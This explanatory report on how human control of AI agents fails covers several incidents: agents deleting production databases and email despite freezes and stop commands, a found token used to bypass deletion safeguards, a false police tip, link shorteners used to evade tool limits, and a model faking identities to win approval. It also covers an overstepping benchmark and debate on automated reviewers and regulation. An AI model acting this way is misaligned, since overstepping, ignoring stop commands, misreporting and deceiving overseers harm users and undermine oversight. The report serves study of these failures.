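In the best-documented incidents, nobody reports having approved the harmful action. The agent either acted without asking or carried on after a person told it to stop. Each of the four cases described here involved a single agent. No account of them mentions an attacker, although attackers can cause similar failures by planting instructions for an agent or disguising what a person is about to approve. Most of the details come from the people affected and the companies responsible, who have an interest in who gets blamed.

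Three of the four agents admitted fault when someone questioned them afterwards. These admissions are poor evidence of why the agents acted. A language model is often answering a question that already contains the accusation, and a claim to have "panicked" would sound equally plausible whatever the real cause.

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. More than a week into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

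Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a more specific version of the instruction, "always show all proposed changes before implementing", but the quote comes from the agent's own apology.

The freeze was a request in a conversation, and the agent could still change the live database without waiting for approval. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. Replit's later fixes included separating databases so that work on an app would not touch live data.

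Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could reverse it, and he seems to have believed this. But Masad said that a one-click restore existed, and The Stack pointed to a rollback feature in Replit's quick-start guide that covered database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin would have done better to check the guide than to ask the agent whether its mistake was reversible.

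### Four messages to an email agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw to sort her email in February 2026. She asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens an agent's history to fit the model's limited working memory. Compaction removed her instruction to wait.

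Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Two intervention points failed. Yue's requirement that the agent get her approval existed only as a sentence in its history, and her attempts to interrupt it had no effect. Tom's Hardware reported that readers later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may not have triggered it. Someone watching an agent delete email can't be expected to remember the exact wording.

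Reports disagree about the damage. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, writes that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The cause is also uncertain. Yue attributes the agent's behavior to compaction, which fits the events well. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. That reply doesn't refute her diagnosis, because her question had just told the agent what the instruction was.

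### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking-management software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a routine task led to the deletion.

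The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. In nine seconds, the command deleted a storage volume containing both the live data and its recent backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and its customers had to work without booking records when people arrived for their cars.

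Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. He also says that the project's settings contained explicit safety rules, and the agent's "confession" lists several it had broken. But the rule it quotes about destructive actions mentions only git commands, which manage versions of code. Strictly, that doesn't include deleting a hosted database, although any sensible reading of the rule would include it.

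The agent's command bypassed a safeguard in Railway's dashboard, which gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Programs used a different interface, where deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that this interface had always run authenticated commands at once and that automated deployment systems relied on it. But Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" when he heard about it.

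Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He doesn't say whether Cursor's approval prompts were on, so it's unclear whether a person had a chance to refuse the command before it reached Railway. His account came out before Railway restored the database. Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. One news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself, but Railway confirmed that the deletion happened.

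### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did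 not rule out submitting forms.

No person reviewed the tip before Claude submitted it, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They still called the delay unacceptable. News reports give the notification date as 7 October, while Anthropic gives it as 8 October.

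Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. It also says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. That may be true of the tip, but only because the police website's filter sent it to a spam folder. In another case in the report, according to Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission".

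Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. New tools blocked all the disclosed cases when the company tested them, but it already knew about those cases.

### Where control failed

These cases and the earlier evidence point to six ways in which human control can fail.

| Failure | Example | What could have helped |
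|---|---|---|
| A person approves without reading | Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands | A second check that doesn't depend on the same person |
| Someone has switched approval off | Claude Code sessions that start with no prompts | An automated reviewer, or narrower access |
| The action never passes through a prompt | Replit, Railway's interface for programs, the police tip | A confirmation step in the system the agent acts on |
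| An instruction to wait disappears from working memory | Yue's inbox | An approval requirement stored outside the conversation |
| The stop command comes too late or has no effect | Yue's inbox, PocketOS | An off-switch outside the conversation, or delayed deletion |
| The executed action differs from the approved one | Possibly a Claude Code deletion in September 2026 | A final check of exactly what the action will affect |

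None of the four incidents clearly shows either of the first two failures, but that doesn't mean those failures are rare. Someone who clicked "approve" on a disastrous command has less reason to publish the story than someone whose agent disobeyed. The tester experiment and the usage records provide better evidence about both failures.

An agent may also try to win approval by deceiving people. In a government cybersecurity test, a model created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs in that test, with the model's usual safeguards off, went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

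In one poorly documented case, an agent's action may have differed from the one a person approved. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make one folder open another. A command that appears to delete one folder could follow such a link and delete files elsewhere. The person might have read the approval prompt carefully and still not have known what they were approving. Tying approval to the exact action, as Hossain and colleagues propose, would help only if the software also worked out which files the command would affect.

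In the police tip case, nobody had told the agent not to submit forms. The table doesn't capture this gap, which exists because a list of forbidden actions covers only those its writer thought of.

None of the four incidents arose in messages between agents. Tests provide clearer examples of failures in these messages, including the garbled handovers in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. But a team could easily lose an instruction to wait, much as Yue's agent did. For example, the manager in the supplier job might tell the orchestrator to show her the email before it goes out, but the orchestrator's brief to the mail sender might include only "email the report". The mail sender could then send the email without breaking any instruction it had received, and the manager could find the cause only by comparing the brief with her request.

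### Overstepping in one run out of five

Incident collections count failures, but they can't show how often agents overstep because nobody knows how many jobs went well. One such collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* from the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 documented cases of overstepping into a benchmark to measure how often agents overstep under test conditions. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, wrote a contract for each task that states the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions fall outside the user's permission. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may not post a reply from the user's account, even if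 the reply leads to the right fix.

The researchers then varied the setting, the possible harm and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance. They ran each task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software. This made 6,864 runs, each by a single agent with a five-minute limit. A run counted as overstepping if the agent took any action listed as outside its permission. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its judgement on overstepping in 97.

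Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs and 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and software to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made little difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The tasks come from situations where agents had already overstepped, and most ordinary jobs probably give agents less reason to overstep. But the benchmark counts only actions listed in advance, so it misses other overstepping, and longer jobs might give agents more opportunities.

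The study's comparisons are more informative than its overall rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when malicious text pushed them towards the same kind of action. Developers have worked hard to make agents resist injected instructions, which may explain the difference. A defence that detects only attacks would miss many cases of overstepping. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), a difference that could be due to chance.

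Agents could also ask a simulated user, who refused any proposed action outside the permission but never volunteered where the limits were. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The overstepping rate was 14.0% in those runs and 21.6% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the effort and the area of work.

Asking may not have caused all of that difference, because some tasks that prompt more questions may also have clearer limits. Even if it did, the overall rate would still have been about 14% had every agent asked in every run. The simulated user also answered every question correctly.

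Some pressures in the benchmark reached the agent in messages from other people or programs, but the main results don't separate these from the rest. The study therefore doesn't show how often a message from another agent leads an agent to overstep.

### Limits that software enforces

The researchers deliberately left agents technically able to take forbidden actions, such as deleting files. The 19.2% therefore shows how well agents respect limits that exist only as instructions. Limits of this kind also failed in the four incidents. Lemkin's freeze, Yue's request to wait, Crane's project rules and Anthropic's list of prohibitions all depended on a model following written instructions, which Crane describes as "advisory, not enforcing".

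An enforced limit holds whatever the model does. If Crane's token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion, even if the agent had forgotten every rule in the project. For Yue, the equivalent would have been email access that let the agent read messages but not delete them. That limit would have held even if compaction had removed instructions from the agent's history.

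Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is also reconsidering how narrowly users can restrict a token. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's post, agents can also connect through a service that uses short-lived tokens with limited permissions. Delayed deletion gives people two days to discover a problem, so they don't have to notice it beforehand. The same approach would work less well for the police tip, since a false statement can mislead someone as soon as they read it.

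Enforced limits can also fail, most obviously when an agent can get the same result another way. Railway's 48-hour delay covered the dashboard but not the interface the agent used. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Limits can also fail because of software faults. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to prevent changes until the user approves a plan. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a user in this mode typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the incident to a critical bug in how the product enforced the mode.

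Some limits are also hard to write as fixed permissions. Yue wanted the agent to delete email, but only after she had approved its suggestions. To enforce that, the mail software would have had to refuse each deletion until she confirmed it. Crane similarly wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent to a person's phone. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if someone had read the message properly. But it would also halt the automated deployment systems that Abdelwahab describes, unless Railway could distinguish them from agents. The PocketOS agent used a token it found on disk, so its command looked to Railway like one from a deployment system.

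A team has the same weakness if its agents share files. In the supplier job, only the mail sender has an email tool, but that may not prevent the researcher and the coder from sending email. If all three can read a folder containing the mail account's password, the coder could write a program that sends email without the tool, which would bypass any approval prompt attached to it.

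## The dispute over how far to rely on human review

Enforced limits leave fewer decisions for people, but someone still has to set the limits and judge the actions that no fixed rule covers. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 21 agent systems, want people to remain the final authority on those actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think current agent designs weaken the abilities people need for this. Anthropic wants an automated reviewer to make most of the decisions. All three agree that people handle the current stream of approval prompts badly.

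### Intent that only the user knows

An automated reviewer judges an action by comparing it with what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues argue that requests are too vague for this. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may change a database, and a user who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file has also authorised any instructions an attacker adds to it. A better model can't work out whether an action is allowed if the answer depends on something the user never wrote down. They cite a study of coding agents in which asking the user questions raised task success by up to 74%.

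In the supplier job, the third recipient might be a consultant the manager hired last week. The email would look the same whether it was a leak or what she wanted.

They also argue that a model acting as judge may be fooled by the same text that fools the agent. An enforced rule such as "read only files in this folder" doesn't have this weakness. Finally, they note that none of the systems they surveyed relied on a model alone to decide what was safe.

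The argument from practice has held up least well, because auto mode became Claude Code's default within months of the survey, and OpenAI and Cursor have automated reviewers too. These products still don't rely on a model alone. Auto mode, for example, keeps the user's own rules and can fall back to manual approval. Anthropic also designed its reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

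The worry about misled judges was partly right. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, Apollo Research tested it with attacks that the company had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. No injected instruction succeeded in Trajectory Labs' tests, but the attacks had been tuned to Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. An attacker who could practise on the current models might do better. People can be misled too, and Anthropic's testers refused few of the commands that auto mode allowed.

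The argument from private intent holds up best, because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had consented to. But it shows only that people have to supply the intent, not that they are good at checking each action against it. The people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules knew what they wanted, yet they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

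Wang and colleagues themselves call current human participation "broken". They want models to draft rules for users to edit, point out ambiguities before work starts, and send only risky actions to a person. This puts them closer to Anthropic's position than their criticism of automated judges suggests. The two differ mainly on who should make the final decision when a model is confident about the user's intent but might be wrong.

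### What supervision does to the supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem in industrial plants that now worries researchers who study AI agents. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine is harder than doing the job all along. An operator's skills fade without practice, yet a failure often calls for unusual actions that take more skill than normal operation. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, whereas someone who suddenly has to take over must act on very little information. Researchers now use the term situation awareness for noticing what is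 happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what may come next.

Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms had to do the monitoring. Making operators keep a log wouldn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

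A manager who has compared suppliers by hand for years might find supplier B's old price suspiciously low. After two years of reading agents' reports, she might no longer notice, and a successor who had never done a comparison would have no experience to draw on. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about the first generation of automated plants, which relied on the skills of former manual operators.

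Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, the training will reward agents for sounding confident. They present this as a risk, not as something anyone has observed in agents.

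The evidence on AI agents specifically is mainly about how closely people pay attention. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and reviewers on GitHub approved more of agents' code over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants tended to supervise the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew, and only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee felt that following an agent's reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

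Other evidence comes from language models that only give advice. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), an eye tracker recorded where people looked while a model guided them through a simulated rescue task. They looked more at the chat and less at the surroundings. Experts kept checking the surroundings, while novices relied more on the model. With the guidance, people rescued more victims per step, but not more in total.

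The claim that supervising agents erodes people's skills rests mostly on evidence from older automation and AI assistants. A direct test would measure the same people's abilities before and after months of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research of this kind. In the experiment with silent code defects, people who frequently used agents did no worse than the other participants, but with 36 participants this is weak evidence against skill decay. The experiment does suggest that losing skills would matter, since advanced programmers fixed far more defects than beginners.

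The comparison with a plant operator also has limits. An operator may have seconds to act, but a person can usually make an agent wait. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that, besides watching agents work, developers set limits beforehand, plan jointly with agents and review the work afterwards. Some give the agent a partial solution to start from, which keeps the developers in practice.

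Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They respond more convincingly to the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that reading an explanation critically takes the same attention and skill that are fading. In the Magentic-UI experiment, a clearer display made people more confident in wrong answers.

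### Handing most approvals to a model

Anthropic argues for automated review on the grounds that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. It reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual approval on every measure it tested. Business customers who use auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes, although the most active teams may have adopted it first. In one internal case, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software, and the automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves because the automated reviewer can't eliminate risk.

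Bainbridge's paper supports part of this. People can answer routine approval prompts without taking in what they are approving, just as operators can fill in a log without taking in what they write. She too wanted machines to watch for rare abnormalities, but she also asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. A user in auto mode doesn't have to look at the actions the reviewer allows, so a mistake may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

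Anthropic's advice also leaves people with a few difficult decisions about work they haven't been following, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. Keeping the routine prompts is a poor solution because they cause approval fatigue. Reviewers would probably learn more from doing some of the work themselves.

High-stakes jobs are also hard to identify in advance. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was doing a routine task in a test environment, so its user would have had little reason to choose it for careful review. The confirmation step that Crane, PocketOS's founder, wants for destructive commands would suit this case better than choosing jobs to review in advance.

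### Remedies and where people have tested them

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies, some for agent developers and some for the organisations that use agents. Few of these remedies have been tried with people who supervise agents.

| Remedy | Example in the supplier job | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The manager answers a question about the plan before reading the report | One experiment on AI plans for writing tasks |
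| Planted errors | The company puts a known wrong price in some reports | Used to measure reviewers, not yet to improve them |
| Rotation and breaks | A colleague takes over approvals after an hour | None known |
| Training | The manager does one comparison a month by hand | Feedback between two rounds of a coding experiment |
| Fewer decisions | Only emails to new recipients need approval | One experiment, with no improvement in refusals |
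| Better information | The prompt shows where an attachment's contents came from | Several small experiments |

Friction means making people think before they can continue. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 on 199 people using AI advice. According to the guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the friction changed people's behaviour but made the system less pleasant to use and didn't affect everyone equally. The guide also warns against adding the same friction everywhere. If reviewers have an impossible deadline, the extra step may take time away from the most serious cases.

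The test closest to reviewing agents' work is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI system had produced for writing tasks. Before reading the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another considered what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

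Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining them with what-if questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Yet people considered the what-if questions more helpful, so user preference is a poor guide to which kind of friction works. Asking what the supplier plan assumes about its prices might lead the manager to check the date of those prices. But the experiment involved writing, and the system didn't act on the outside world.

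Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. Bainbridge warned that operators would lose trust in a computer that was made to fail more often. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might help preserve that trust. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate performance.

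Rotation brings in a fresh reviewer who doesn't know what the agents did earlier. That matters little for a self-contained approval, but a reviewer taking over a long job would need a proper handover, like the one the operators got by arriving early for their shifts.

Bainbridge suggested training operators by having them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she wanted training to cover general strategies. She also thought the most successful systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The nearest evidence from AI agents is the improvement after feedback in the silent-defect experiment, but that improvement may not reflect better skills.

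Giving people better information has more support than giving them fewer decisions. Yan's participants refused overreaching actions slightly less often when a model selected which actions to show them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see what had happened earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that well-timed checks saved time, but their experiment wasn't designed to test whether people refuse dangerous actions.

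Software could help reviewers by choosing which decisions to show them and attaching the evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the decision a user was about to object to, using real coding sessions cut off just before the objection. Organising each session into linked requests, actions and responses improved the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1. The test also leaves out bad decisions that no user noticed. Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with five real research tasks, which is too few to show that it helps people catch more errors.

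### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set it to apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance. Most systems already in use before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

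The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't mention agent teams or require a person to approve every action. It would probably cover a team that ranks job applicants, but probably not the supplier job.

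International guidance from a 2026 meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore addresses agents directly, though it isn't law. Its tenth principle calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can combine individual approvals with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. If agents delegate work, whoever runs the orchestration should maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain. In the supplier job, that would mean making sure the manager's limit on recipients reaches the mail sender.

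The guidance allows organisations to relax approval as agents prove reliable. This makes sense if someone has measured the agents' errors independently, but a record of approvals alone would be weak evidence of reliability. The same problem applies to Cheng and Cheng's similar proposal. Choosing which actions to review by whether they can be reversed also helps security more than credibility, since it probably wouldn't cover the search that found the old price.

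### Passing an audit and failing a test

A system could satisfy a checklist based on these rules and still fail researchers' tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test would have reviewers supervise the system for a set time and measure whether they notice and correct errors.

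Suppose a company uses an agent team to rank job applicants. Its reviewers are trained, can overrule any rejection and have a stop button, so the company passes the checklist. It would still pass if researchers planted ten wrongful rejections and the reviewers caught two. It is less clear whether the company would have broken the law, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively but doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

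Empirical tests take a lot of work, and small ones prove little. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. But if real errors occur once in 200 decisions, a test with 100 errors at that rate would take 20,000 decisions. Planting errors more densely would shorten the test but probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and adding empirical tests where the results are unclear. For high-risk systems, a checklist that finds no problems seems a weak reason to skip the empirical test.

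Some tests of a team are much easier to run because they examine the software instead of the reviewer's attention. Zhu and Cai want people to be able to pause the work, revoke an agent's credentials and restore a safe state. An auditor could press the stop button mid-job and check whether every agent stops, including those in the background. They could also leave the manager's limit on recipients out of the orchestrator's brief and check whether the mail sender can still email a stranger.
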